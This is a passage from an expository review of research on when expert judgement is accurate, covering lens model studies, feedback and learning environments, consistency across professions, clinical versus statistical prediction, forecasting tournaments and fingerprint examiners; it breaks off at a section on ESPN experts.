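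#### How accurate were the judges?

The average accuracy of 0.56 probably overstates how well professionals judge. Many of the experiments gave participants repeated chances to learn the task, and average accuracy in those was 0.60, compared with 0.44 in the rest. Some of that gap is due to easier tasks, since R_e was also higher where people could learn (0.82 compared with 0.72). *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) left out studies with feedback or chances to learn, arguing that business managers and physicians often get little feedback in their daily work.

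In the working paper, experts' accuracy averaged 0.49 and novices' averaged 0.56, but the experts' tasks were less predictable. After Karelaia and Hogarth allowed for this and for differences in C, expertise had no significant effect on accuracy or matching, though experts had a higher R_s. Only 27 of the tasks involved experts, and the experts and novices were generally judging different things. Having the same experts do more than one task is a fairer way to separate the effect of the task from that of the person.

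### Weather forecasters on two tasks

*The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (Stewart, Roebber and Bosart, 1997) examined forecasts of temperature and precipitation. Accuracy differed much more between the two tasks than between forecasters. The researchers could also use the properties of the tasks to predict how the forecasts would differ, and a task's predictability was an excellent indicator of accuracy. Someone deciding how far to rely on one of these forecasts would therefore have found it more useful to know whether it was for temperature or precipitation than to know who had made it.

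The forecasters were highly accurate and agreed closely with one another. They did better than a forecasting model then in operational use and about as well as a linear regression. Their skill helps explain why they agreed, because people who are all near the limit of what their cues allow can't differ much. In a field with both good and bad practitioners, the choice of expert could matter far more.

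Stewart and colleagues attribute part of the forecasters' accuracy to high-quality information and to "guidance" based on a computer model, which is itself a very good cue. The physics of the atmosphere limits how accurate any forecast can be, but the predictability of a forecaster's task also depends on the instruments and models other people have built. A forecaster with the same training but no guidance would have a harder task and probably look like a worse expert.

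### Uncertain outcomes in a predictable game

Skill can still be valuable when R_e is low. Suppose a poker player correctly judges that she has an 80% chance of winning each of half her hands and a 20% chance of winning each of the others. Nobody with the same information could predict the results better. Yet the correlation between her stated chances and the results of individual hands is only 0.6, because many hands depend on cards still to come.

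If she bets $10 at even odds on each good hand and folds the bad ones, she makes an average of $6 per bet (0.8 × $10 − 0.2 × $10). She still loses one bet in five, so after a few hands she may be behind a worse player, but after several thousand she will almost certainly be ahead.

In roulette, by contrast, nothing a player can observe on a fair wheel makes one number more likely than another, so practice can't improve the bets. To tell a task like poker from one like roulette, researchers have to ask whether any cue separates the more promising cases from the less promising ones.

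The example also shows that R_e depends on the choice of criterion. R_e is modest if the criterion is whether she wins the next hand, and close to 1 if the criterion is her long-run rate of profit from each type of hand. The same expert may look poor when researchers score single cases and very good when they score averages over many.

### Valuing a company and predicting its share price

Small changes in the question can make an even larger difference in finance. Suppose a firm made £10 million in profit last year, and an analyst studies its published orders and forecasts £15 million for this year. Orders can be a good cue to profits, so the task may be quite predictable. The analyst will also learn how accurate the forecast was when the firm publishes its accounts.

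But other investors can read about the orders too. If they also expect £15 million, they will already have bid up the shares. If the firm then announces a profit of £15 million, the analyst will have been right, but the news should not move the price. If it announces £18 million, the price will probably rise because nobody expected the extra £3 million.

In lens model terms, the analyst forecasting profit is trying to predict the criterion from public cues. The change in the share price depends largely on the error those cues leave, which the same cues can't predict. This holds even if the market price is wrong, and investors who have better information or use it better could still beat the market.

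Researchers must also choose carefully which price to ask people to predict. Someone who predicts that every share will close tomorrow at today's price will be extremely accurate, because a £50 share rarely becomes a £5 share overnight. Across a range of shares, the correlation between predicted and actual prices would be close to 1, but the forecasts wouldn't help anyone decide what to buy.

Valuations are hard to check because nobody can observe what a company is "really" worth. A profit forecast can be compared with the actual profit, but a valuation of a private firm may be comparable only with other valuations or with the price a buyer pays. If the buyer relied on the valuation when making an offer, a close match between valuation and price is poor evidence that the valuation was accurate.

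### Estimating the ceiling from data

A poker player can calculate the limits of prediction from the rules, and an economic argument suggests that the limit for share prices is low. Most professions have no such rules or argument, so researchers can estimate the limit by giving many people the same data, asking them to build the best predictive models they can, and measuring how well the winning models do.

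The Fragile Families Challenge did this for children's and families' lives. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues reported the results in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). The organisers gave 160 teams data from a long-running American study that had followed children from birth. The data included nearly 13,000 variables on more than 4,000 families, covering the years up to age nine. The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted and how much material hardship it had faced. They saw the outcomes for only half of the families. The organisers tested the models on the other half, so that a team couldn't do well by fitting quirks of the cases it had seen.

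Each model's score measured how much it reduced the squared error compared with predicting the average for everyone. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means perfect prediction. The best scores were only about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The best models only slightly outperformed a simple model with four predictors chosen by the organisers.

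The square roots of these scores give correlations of roughly 0.45 and 0.22, which can stand in for R_e. By the lens model, an expert with the same data and a G and R_s of 0.8 each would have an accuracy of about 0.29 for grades or hardship and 0.14 for the other outcomes. The Challenge did not test this, because it did not compare its statistical models with teachers or social workers.

The best score is only a *lower* bound on how predictable these families' futures were, so it doesn't prove that they were mostly unpredictable. Many teams tried and got stuck at a similar level, which makes it less likely that a cleverer method would do much better with the same data, but doesn't rule it out. The teams had far more variables than families to learn from, so there may have been real patterns that they couldn't tell from coincidences. The same methods might have found those patterns with records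 on a million families.

The result also applies only to the cues in the data. A teacher who sees a child every day might know about a new friendship or a sick grandparent that the survey missed. In the lens model, this knowledge would appear as a positive C, and the teacher could exceed the estimated ceiling. Also, if some of the recorded grades were wrong, even a perfect forecast of the true grades would have scored below 1.

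Measuring the ceiling on accuracy directly would require groups of families with identical records. If 10 out of 100 such families were evicted, the best prediction a model could make from those records would be a 10% chance of eviction for each family. But with nearly 13,000 variables, no two families are likely to match.

Researchers can still narrow the range of plausible ceilings. They can train the same model on 500, 1,000 and 2,000 families, and if its accuracy is still rising at 2,000, the ceiling is probably higher than its latest score. They can measure some outcomes twice to estimate how much of the apparent unpredictability comes from errors in the records. They can also add cues that experienced practitioners say they use and check whether the predictions improve. If accuracy stops rising with more cases and better cues, and the outcome measures are sound, a low ceiling is a much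 more convincing explanation for the experts' failures.

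## When does experience improve judgement?

People may learn the wrong lesson from years of work, or nothing at all, even where the available information would support very accurate judgements. Much depends on the feedback they get. Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment *kind* if feedback is accurate and plentiful and connects outcomes to the judgements or actions behind them, and *wicked* if feedback is poor, misleading or missing.

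*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) illustrates a wicked environment with a story from the medical writer Lewis Thomas. In the early twentieth century, a physician in a New York hospital was known for recognising typhoid fever early. He thought the appearance of the tongue revealed the disease, so he felt patients' tongues before predicting who would fall ill. His predictions were always right, but he was infecting the patients himself because he did not wash his hands between them, a detail Kahneman and Klein add in their version.

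The physician got clear feedback on exactly what he had predicted, and every case confirmed his theory about tongues. Anyone who checked his predictions against the patients' later condition would have found every prediction accurate. He would have learned the truth only by making some predictions without touching the patient. The story is an anecdote, but it shows that an accurate record is poor evidence of skill if the prediction, or the way the expert makes it, can bring about the outcome.

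### Where people learn and where they judge

Hogarth and his co-authors explain such mistakes by distinguishing the setting where people learn, such as a firm's past hiring, from the setting where they apply what they learned, such as judging this year's applicants. Experience is a good guide if the two settings match. The table shows six ways they can match or differ, using the example of a manager who wants to predict how well applicants will do the job.

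| How the two settings compare | Example | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| They match exactly | Test scores predict performance perfectly | Kind |
| They match apart from random error | Test scores predict performance imperfectly | Kind |
| Past experience leaves out some kinds of case | The manager has never seen low scorers at work, because the firm did not hire them | Wicked |
| Past experience includes cases that no longer occur | The best candidates have stopped applying, and the manager does not know | Wicked |
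| Something systematic has changed the outcomes | The firm gave the people it hired special help, which made them perform better | Wicked |
| They have nothing in common | The manager judges by physical appearance, which is unrelated to performance | Wicked |

Outcomes in a kind environment can still be very hard to predict. If test scores are only weakly related to performance, a manager who learns from accurate feedback may predict worse than one who learns from a biased sample in a more predictable job. With more experience, the first manager can still estimate the relationship between scores and performance more accurately, because random errors average out in a larger sample. But a manager who hires only high scorers won't learn how low scorers would have performed, even after 500 hires.

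The last row of the table fits the scheme less well. A manager who relies on appearance but gets accurate feedback on everyone could discover that good-looking employees do no better than the rest. If they never discover this, something else must have gone wrong, such as the manager remembering only the cases that support the belief.

People can learn to expect change if it follows a pattern they can see in their past experience, as the seasons do, so a changing environment is not always wicked.

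Hogarth and Soyer (2016) argue that much learning is tacit, and that people are typically unaware and uncritical of the conditions in which they learn. This helps explain why people don't notice when those conditions differ from the ones in which they use what they learned. Assuming that the two match is also easy, and often good enough when a person needs only a rough answer. Even someone who knows that cases are missing may have no good way to correct for them. For example, a manager may recognise that they have no experience of low scorers but still not know whether those people would have done badly.

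The scheme helps to show whether poor judgement calls for better training or better feedback. Hogarth and colleagues say that any errors in a kind environment must come from the person, who may be combining the information badly. This is too strong where there is random error, because even the best possible judge will sometimes be wrong. But if a person's errors go well beyond what chance would produce, and the feedback is sound, it makes sense to look at how the person is using the cues.

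### A manager who hires at random

Hillel Einhorn and Hogarth pointed out in 1978, as Larrick and Feiler explain, that managers usually learn how the people they hired perform, but not how the people they turned down would have done. This can make a manager with no skill look and feel like a good judge of people.

Suppose that 100 people apply for 20 jobs, and 70 of them would succeed if they got one. The manager interviews everyone and chooses carefully, but the choices are no better than drawing names from a hat. On average, the result is:

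| | Would succeed | Would fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Rejected | 56 | 24 | 80 |

The manager sees only the first row, where 14 of the 20 people hired (70%) do well, so the interviews seem to work. But the rejected applicants would have done well at the same rate.

A manager who picks 20 of these applicants at random has about a 97% chance of seeing more successes than failures, and about a one in twelve chance of seeing at least 17 successes. Even a manager who chose worse than random might never suspect it. If only 12 of the 20 people hired succeeded (60%), the manager would still have hired more good employees than bad ones, although 58 of the 80 rejected applicants (73%) would have succeeded.

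If the firm also trains new employees well, the record looks even better. Suppose good mentors turn three of the six likely failures into successes. The manager now sees 17 successes in 20 and may take credit for the mentors' work.

To measure the manager's skill, the firm needs information about the second row. It could hire a few applicants at random and compare them with the manager's choices, though this means taking on some people the manager expects to fail. It could also follow the careers of rejected applicants at other firms, but those jobs may be easier or harder. A model trained only on records of people the firm hired would lack the same information.

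Cases can also disappear after the decision. Failed businesses close, so a would-be entrepreneur who looks at the firms still trading will probably overestimate the chance of success. Investment companies drop funds that have performed badly, so the past returns of the remaining funds overstate how well funds did overall. Journalists who study only successful businesses may find that most of the founders took bold risks, but they can't tell whether those risks helped without knowing how many failed founders took them too.

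### Missing, late and unclear feedback

Sometimes experts never find out whether they were right. Larrick and Feiler give the example of a clinical psychologist, who may never learn for certain whether a patient has the condition diagnosed. They also describe research which found that people who get no feedback can greatly overestimate their own performance, but become more modest when they expect prompt and accurate feedback. If so, telling people that their judgements will be checked may make them less overconfident even before the checking starts.

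Emergency physicians get only some of the feedback they want. They see whether a patient is stable an hour later, but often don't learn how the patient is doing a year later. When they do, the outcome is hard to interpret because other doctors' treatment and the patient's own behaviour will have affected it. Good records could help with the delay by preserving what the physician thought at the time, but they wouldn't show whether the first decision or the later care was responsible for the outcome.

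Doctors also learn less about what happened to patients who don't return, which can distort their view of how well their treatments work. They will see too many of their failures if patients who recover have no reason to come back, and too few if dissatisfied patients go to another doctor. Doctors who don't know why patients stay away can't tell whether they are overestimating or underestimating their treatments.

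In other work, feedback is exact up to a limit and vague beyond it. Statisticians call such data *censored*. A shop manager with unsold coats knows exactly how many customers wanted one, but if the coats sell out, the manager knows only that demand was at least as high as the stock. Suppose demand is equally likely to be 80, 100 or 120 coats, and the shop stocks 100. Sales will be 80, 100 or 100, an average of about 93, though average demand is 100. If the manager treats sales as demand and orders 93 coats next time, average sales will fall to about 89, and the next order may be smaller still.

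In experiments on this problem by Feiler, Tong and Larrick, people underestimated average demand, even when they had basic training in supply chain management and incentives to be accurate. Managers may underestimate their staff for a similar reason. They notice when an employee fails to finish the work, but when the employee finishes it, they don't see how much more the employee could have done.

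People can also cut off their own feedback by avoiding whatever went badly, which researchers call the "hot stove" effect. Suppose a new production method beats the old one in seven weeks out of ten, and ten factories each try it for a week. About three will have a bad week, and if their managers go back to the old method, they will never find out that the new one is usually better. The other seven will keep using the new method, so they would probably find out if it were actually worse. People therefore tend to stay wrong for longer when they underrate an option than when they overrate it.

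Trying a rejected option again can show whether it was wrong to reject it, but doing so can be risky. Larrick and Feiler contrast ordinary life with video games, in which a player can try a foolish jump, fail at once and start again. A commuter who always drives the same way home could test another route at little risk, but a doctor can't give patients a treatment that seems worse just to see what happens. People whose mistakes do the most harm may have the fewest chances to discover that their beliefs are wrong.

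### What kind of feedback helps?

Laboratory studies give little support for the idea that people learn well simply from seeing the outcome of every judgement. Karelaia and Hogarth compared the first and last blocks of trials in studies where people had a chance to learn a task. Over an average of 103 trials, people's accuracy, measured as the correlation between judgements and outcomes, rose by 0.18 from a starting average of 0.41. People did learn, but this doesn't show that seeing outcomes was the reason.

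The studies used three main kinds of feedback. Suppose that people are predicting which job applicants will succeed from test scores and interview ratings:

- *Outcome feedback* tells them whether each applicant succeeded.
- *Cognitive feedback* tells them how they have been judging, for example that they have given interviews twice as much weight as test scores.
- *Task information* tells them how the cues relate to success, for example that test scores are actually the better predictor.

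| Feedback | Accuracy at the start | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Task information | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| None | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Cognitive feedback | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Outcome feedback | 0.44 | 0.15 |

This comparison is unfair because people who received task information started with the lowest accuracy and so had the most room to improve. The average for tasks without feedback is also rough, since there were only ten of them. After adjusting for starting levels and other differences between the tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that outcome or cognitive feedback helped. Task information did help people weight the cues correctly and apply those weights consistently. It raised the product of G and R_s, the lens model's measures of those two abilities, by roughly 0.1. The case for task information is better than the case for outcomes alone, but it is not overwhelming, because the effect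 on accuracy itself was not statistically significant.

Outcomes teach so little in an uncertain task because one person rarely sees enough of them to distinguish a real pattern from chance. Suppose that 70% of applicants with relevant experience succeed, compared with 60% of those without it. If a manager hires 20 of each and sees how all 40 perform, there is still about a 30% chance that the inexperienced group will do at least as well as the experienced one. The manager could then reasonably conclude that experience is useless. Someone with results for thousands of employees can simply tell the manager that experience is worth ten percentage points.

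Earlier studies fit this explanation. Outcome feedback helped in simple tasks, such as those with two cues, but not in complex, uncertain ones, where it could even hinder learning. A person who changes strategy after every surprising result may do worse than one who sticks to a roughly sensible rule.

Professionals may still learn from outcomes despite these results. A weather forecaster sees the result of a forecast every day for years, which is far more practice than 103 trials, and has scientific training to help interpret those results. The laboratory tasks also differed from much real work because their cues were often unrelated. Where cues overlapped a great deal, the product of G and R_s averaged 0.83 in studies that gave people a chance to learn and 0.46 in those that did not. Where cues were independent, the averages were almost the same, at 0.73 and 0.72. Overlap may help because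 someone who misses one cue can get much of the same information from another. But the size of the gap under high overlap is uncertain because the comparison is between different studies, with only about a dozen tasks in each group.

### Practice and years of work

Years in a job are a poor measure of practice. People usually improve quickly at first and then level off if they keep doing the same things. A doctor could spend 10,000 hours on elementary cases without becoming good at difficult ones. In Hogarth's terms, the doctor learns from easy cases, which don't include the ones where good judgement is most needed.

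Ericsson argued that people need *deliberate practice* to reach the highest levels. This means working with full attention on a specific, unfamiliar task that is relevant to later challenges, such as a new tennis shot. A player might need that shot only twice in an ordinary match, but a coach can set it up a hundred times and correct each attempt. Deliberate practice therefore improves the learning environment as well as adding hours of practice.

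Researchers arrived at the well-known figure of 10,000 hours by finding people who had become experts and working out how long they had spent on their field. This leaves out the people who gave up, often because they showed little early promise. Larrick and Feiler suggest that 10,000 hours is closer to what a gifted person needs than to what an average person would need. The time also varies widely among people who succeed, and some chess players have become grandmasters after only 3,000 hours. Long practice seems necessary for great skill in many fields, but the hours experts have put in don't show how far anyone else would get with the same practice.

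Psychotherapists gain a lot of experience but rarely get prompt, clear feedback on their long-term failures. Early studies found that practising clinical psychologists were no better than psychology students at psychological diagnosis, which suggests that professional experience had added little to their skill.

This doesn't settle whether therapists get better at treating people, which is a different task from diagnosis. They may learn from patients' reactions how to keep them talking or coming back. The comparison was also between different people, so it can't show how any one of them changed. A better test follows the same therapists over many years and compares how their early and late patients fare. It also has to account for how ill the patients were, because a clinic might send its hardest cases to its most experienced staff, whose results could then get worse even as their skill improved.

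### Learning from other people

People can learn from others' experience as well as their own. They know which mushrooms are poisonous, for example, because other people ate them and fell ill. Larrick and Feiler call this collective learning. It can give a person skill in a field where personal feedback would never have been good enough.

Collective learning can overcome several of the failures described above. A doctor may see too few patients to notice a weak cue, but researchers can combine the records of thousands. In the hiring example, a manager with 20 employees in each group had about a 30% chance of missing the benefit of experience. With 1,000 in each group, the chance would be close to zero. Researchers can also follow patients for years after they leave the hospital. They can run controlled experiments to compare people who received a treatment with similar people who did not,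 the comparison the typhoid physician never made.

Individuals can then receive the results as task information. A medical student learns from a textbook that a symptom points to a disease before meeting anyone who has the disease. The training programme for neonatal nurses worked the same way.

But a whole profession can also be wrong. Doctors accepted bloodletting for centuries, though it harmed their patients. Professional baseball teams long overvalued players' speed and undervalued their patience and power as hitters. Before the financial crisis, many investors used a formula to estimate how risks were linked, but it didn't account for how mortgage failures could spread as house prices fell. In each case, people had plenty of shared experience and interpreted it the same way, so pooling more of it would not have helped much. Someone had to test the shared belief, or try something different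 and compare the results.

Experienced people may also struggle to pass on what they know. As a skill becomes automatic, they lose track of the steps, and their accounts of how they judge can be incomplete or wrong. A method that helps beginners may also not suit experienced people. In one study that Larrick and Feiler describe, doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs, from written lists of the visible features, or from a list followed by the photograph. Trainee doctors were more accurate when they read the list before seeing the photograph, probably because it drew their attention to features they would have missed. Family doctors and dermatologists were less accurate when they used the list, perhaps because it interfered with a routine that already led them to the right features.

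Trainees who know the right cues still need practice with good feedback to learn to use them, and simulators can provide it. A pilot can rehearse an engine failure many times without waiting for a real one or risking a crash. Simulation can also help people judge probabilities. In experiments by Hogarth and Soyer, people watched a random process produce one outcome after another, then gave quite accurate answers to problems that people usually get wrong, and their confidence in those answers was justified. But trainees can only learn from a simulator what its designers know. If the designers have misunderstood how an engine fails, pilots will practise the wrong response, even if the feedback is prompt and clear.

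Ward rounds carry a similar risk. A medical student who suggests a diagnosis hears at once whether the senior doctor agrees, which is much quicker than waiting to see what happens to the patient. If the senior doctor has learned from good evidence, the student can learn in a few minutes what took other people years. But the feedback is the senior doctor's opinion, and if it is wrong, the student learns the mistake just as quickly.

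## Does expert performance vary across fields as the theory predicts?

If predictable tasks and good feedback make experts skilled, weather forecasters should outperform stockbrokers on any fair measure of judgement. Thomas and Lawrence attribute low competence in some professions to outcomes that are hard to measure, poor feedback, and a lack of accurate assessment tools or decision aids. They also discuss a "process–performance paradox", in which experts know more and decide faster than novices but do not get better results. A test of the theory therefore has to compare experts' judgements rather than their knowledge or speed.

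### Consistency and agreement in eight professions

Shanteau later collected correlations for experts' consistency with themselves and their agreement with each other. The last column of the table divides agreement by consistency, which helps show why experts disagree.

| Profession | Consistency | Agreement | Agreement ÷ consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasters | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
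| Livestock judges | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Polygraph examiners | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Auditors | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Grain inspectors | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Pathologists | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| Clinical psychologists | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| Stockbrokers | below 0.40 | 0.32 | above 0.80 |

Weather forecasters rank highest on both measures and stockbrokers lowest, as the theory predicts. The middle of the table fits the theory less well. Shanteau had classed grain inspectors and livestock judges as good performers, but the grain inspectors were only a little more consistent than the pathologists, and the livestock judges agreed with each other less than the pathologists did. Polygraph examiners, who try to detect lies from bodily reactions such as sweating, were very consistent but agreed with each other about as poorly as stockbrokers.

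Two experts can disagree because they hold different views, or because each of them is inconsistent. If both are equally consistent and their random errors are unrelated, then:

agreement = (correlation between their average opinions) × consistency

Dividing agreement by consistency therefore estimates how closely the experts would agree if each judged every case many times and reported the average.

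For livestock judges the figure is 0.52, so inconsistency explains almost none of their disagreement. They were rating the overall breeding quality of pigs. Each judge seems to have had a stable idea of a good pig that other judges did not share. Suppose leanness, sound legs and litter size vary independently. One judge adds up leanness and legs, and another adds up legs and litter size. Each could give every pig the same score a month later, but the two judges' scores would correlate at only 0.50, because legs are the only trait they both count.

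Whether this counts against the theory depends on what breeding quality means. If it means how well a pig's offspring turn out, at least one of those judges is using the wrong traits, and breeders' records could show which. If it depends partly on what a breeder wants, each judge may be skilled at applying a different standard.

Clinical psychologists agreed with each other less than the livestock judges did, but their ratio of 0.91 suggests that they mostly shared a view of the cases and applied it inconsistently. Averaging several judgements of the same case from each psychologist would bring their answers much closer together, but it would not do so for livestock judges.

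These ratios are rough. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the pathologists' 1.10 must come from chance, errors the doctors shared, or combining figures that aren't comparable. The agreement figure comes from only three pathologists, whom the psychologist Hillel Einhorn studied in the 1970s.

Agreement is also a poor guide to how predictable a task is. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites agreement between judges of 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine. The economic figures are close to those for weather forecasters, though next year's economy is much harder to predict than tomorrow's temperature. Economists mostly work from the same published statistics, which would make their forecasts similar whether or not they were accurate.

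#### Could differences in method explain the pattern?

Consistency should be a better test than agreement, because random error limits accuracy in every field. But researchers have measured it in different ways. Ashton (2000) reviewed studies in which professionals judged the same cases twice, on tasks reasonably like their everyday work. Some researchers repeated cases within one session, and others waited between a few days and several months. Average consistency differed between fields, but also between these two designs. If researchers had mostly tested forecasters within a session and psychologists months apart, part of the gap between the two professions would come from the delay. Ashton found the studies "extremely variable" in approach and quality, and called knowledge of the subject "quite meager".

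The choice of cases matters too, because consistency is the share of the variance in an expert's judgements that comes from differences between cases rather than random error. Suppose a doctor's average severity ratings have a variance of 4 across a broad mix of patients, and her random error has a variance of 1. Her consistency is 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.80. If a researcher then gives her only patients with the same serious disease, the variance of her average ratings might fall to 1. Her consistency would then fall to 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.50, even though her errors were the same size as before. A weather forecaster whose cases span winter and summer therefore has a large advantage on this measure.

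Some of the gap between 0.98 and 0.44 is probably real, because only very large differences in method could produce all of it. The finer ordering deserves little trust. Experts are also inconsistent outside the fields that are difficult according to the theory. *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* cites examples from agriculture and weather forecasting as well as clinical psychology and finance.

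### Accuracy on a common scale

The lens model measures accuracy as the correlation between judgements and outcomes, which can be compared across fields. *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation* pooled 29 studies, in which 1,032 people performed 43 judgement tasks. The average correlation was 0.42 overall, 0.22 in psychology and 0.58 in other professional areas. Squaring these figures shows that judgements could account for about 5% of the variation in outcomes in psychology and 34% in the other areas.

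The theory predicts this gap, and it is large. But these averages can't show whether the psychologists had poor cues or used good cues badly. They also depend on which tasks researchers chose. Meteorologists might have a reputation as poor judges if researchers had studied only their hail forecasts. Kaufmann and colleagues list a study in which seven meteorologists estimated the chance of hail from radar scans with an accuracy of 0.43. That is far below the 0.96 they list for temperature forecasts, and slightly below the 0.47 that Hammond's clinical psychologists achieved with inkblot scores.

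How well pathologists seem to perform can also depend heavily on the criterion. In one of Einhorn's studies, three pathologists rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, from biopsy slides of 193 patients, and Einhorn compared their ratings with how long each patient survived. The psychologist Robyn Dawes, who later reviewed the study, reported that the correlations were virtually zero. The doctors could see the relevant cues but did not combine them in a way that predicted survival. When Einhorn used a regression to combine the individual features they had recorded from the slides, those features did predict survival.

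Removing the pathologists' random error would not have improved their predictions of survival. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* compares experts with statistical models of their own judgements, and the models' accuracy differed from the pathologists' by only 0.01. The pathologists would probably have done much better at judging whether a slide showed Hodgkin's disease at all. They can check that diagnosis against further tests within days, while survival takes years to observe and depends heavily on treatment.

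### Calibration in rain forecasts and case histories

The meteorologist Allan Murphy and the statistician Robert Winkler examined probability forecasts of rain by the US National Weather Service. The forecasters, who get some of the quickest and clearest feedback of any professionals, were very well calibrated across most of the probability scale.

Stuart Oskamp's 1965 study of clinical judgement found, by contrast, that more information made judges more confident without making them noticeably more accurate. He gave clinical psychologists and students the case history of a real patient in four stages and asked 25 multiple-choice questions about the patient after each one. Each question had five options, so guessing would have given 20% correct. Accuracy was 26% after the first stage and 28% after the last, while average confidence rose from 33% to 53%.

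However, researchers have also found good calibration among people who forecast interest rates and horse races, where no one can predict single outcomes with much certainty. Good calibration therefore does not require a predictable task, so comparisons of calibration test the theory's claim about feedback more than its claim about predictability.

A 1923 study of maize judges by Henry Wallace, later vice president of the United States, fits this reading. Ears of maize are inanimate, unchanging and easy to measure, so by several rows of Shanteau's table the judges should have done well, but they did badly. They would have learned which ears were best only if somebody had planted seed from those ears and weighed the crop.

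### Clinicians against formulas

Meehl's 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians with simple formulas at predicting outcomes such as success in training and whether parolees reoffended. The formulas did at least as well in nearly every study. A larger review by William Grove and colleagues, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), covered 136 studies of human health and behaviour. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the analysis, they substantially outperformed clinicians in 33% to 47% of the studies, while clinicians substantially outperformed them in only 6% to 16%. The remaining studies, around half, showed no large difference.

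The average result fits the theory. Human behaviour is hard to predict, clinicians often don't learn what happens to their patients, and a formula always applies the same weights. A statistician can also fit the formula to hundreds of known outcomes, which is better feedback than most clinicians get.

The details fit the theory less well. The formulas' advantage was similar across kinds of task and judge and did not depend on the judges' experience, whereas the theory predicts that clinicians should catch up where their feedback is good. Perhaps none of the tasks offered very good feedback, since the review did not cover work such as soil judging or weather forecasting. Clinicians also did worse relative to the formulas when they had information from interviews, perhaps because a vivid impression of a person distracted them from better cues.

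### Political forecasts, long and short

Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* is the best-known evidence of expert failure. His forecasters typically had a doctorate and had worked in their field for an average of 12 years. They gave probabilities for three possible outcomes, such as whether some quantity would rise, fall or stay about the same. They barely outperformed a rule that gave each outcome a 33% chance. They beat Berkeley undergraduates, so their knowledge helped, but years of experience made no clear difference to their accuracy.

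Experts can know something useful and still score no better than someone who always says 50%, because scoring rules penalise overconfidence. One common rule, the Brier score, is twice the squared difference between the stated probability and the result for a yes-or-no question (1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not), so lower is better. Always saying 50% scores 0.5. A forecaster who is right 60% of the time but always claims to be 90% sure averages 2 × (0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9²) = 0.66. If she had claimed to be 60% sure, she would have averaged 0.48.

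Later forecasting tournaments were more encouraging. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored four, in which thousands of people answered questions such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011. Each season had over 100 questions and lasted about nine months (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023, *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*). The organisers named the top 2% of forecasters "superforecasters" and put them in teams together.

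If luck had put these people at the top, their scores should have fallen back towards the average in the following season, but they became more accurate. Mellers and colleagues take this as evidence that skill explains at least part of their success, and they cite a comparison in which superforecasters outperformed intelligence analysts by roughly 30% on the same questions. The superforecasters' new teams shared more information and examined their mistakes more thoroughly than ordinary teams did. This teamwork could explain much of the improvement, but luck alone could not have kept so many people at the top.

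The superforecasters answered questions with shorter time horizons than Tetlock's experts did, and the tournaments also selected people for accuracy and let them see many results within months. The contrast between long and short forecasts is what the theory predicts, but we can't tell from these studies how much of it comes from the time horizon.

The superforecasters' backgrounds fit awkwardly with Simon's account, which ties intuition to patterns that a person has met many times in a particular field. They came from fields such as pharmacy and photography, and no one could have been a specialist in all the topics they forecast. Atanasov and Himmelstein roughly rank five groups of predictors of forecasting skill by strength. A record of accuracy comes first, and measures of expertise, such as education, publications and knowledge of the subject, come last.

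A likely explanation is that superforecasters had a general skill at estimating probabilities, which is useful across many subjects. They were also highly intelligent, open-minded and motivated, and they revised their predictions often. In tests by Mellers and colleagues, they matched or outperformed other forecasters and undergraduates at tasks such as interpreting words like "likely" consistently across events. This kind of deliberate calculation probably transfers more easily than pattern recognition does.

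### Fingerprint examiners

Fingerprint examiners compare a print from a crime scene with a print from a known person. In casework, they seldom get independent confirmation of their conclusions. A suspect may confess, but a conviction does little to confirm the match if the jury relied on the examiner's testimony.

Fingerprint examiners nevertheless do well in controlled studies. Bradford Ulery and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. The examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of comparisons between different people's prints, and wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5% of comparisons between prints from the same person. The researchers retested 72 of the examiners about seven months later, and these examiners repeated roughly 90% of their decisions. Jason Tangen and colleagues (2011), in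 *Identifying fingerprint expertise*, used pairs of prints that looked alike but came from different people. Qualified examiners called fewer than 1% of these pairs matches, while novices did so more than half the time.

The most plausible explanation for these results is that examiners learn during training, when their teachers can give them prints from known fingers and correct each answer. If so, the results don't contradict the view that good feedback is essential, though they appear to. Learning this way fits Hogarth's account, provided that the training prints resemble those in casework. The task also has most of the other features that Shanteau associates with good expert performance. Prints don't change, an examiner can compare them one detail at a time, and a clear print contains a great deal of information.

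But these studies did not include training on known prints, so they can't confirm the explanation. A better test would compare examiners who trained on many known prints to those who learned mostly from the opinions of senior colleagues.

The low error rates also need some caution. Examiners could answer "inconclusive" on hard pairs instead of guessing, and they knew they were in a study. Researchers also judged them by whether their answers were correct, but judged Grove's clinicians by how they compared with a formula. Part of the apparent difference in skill between the two professions therefore comes from the different standards.

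### Basketball experts and jars of marbles

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by giving the same people two tasks with the same structure. *A Sharp Test of the Portability of Expertise* (Green, Rao and Rothschild, 2016) did this with writers, analysts and executives at the sports network ESPN.

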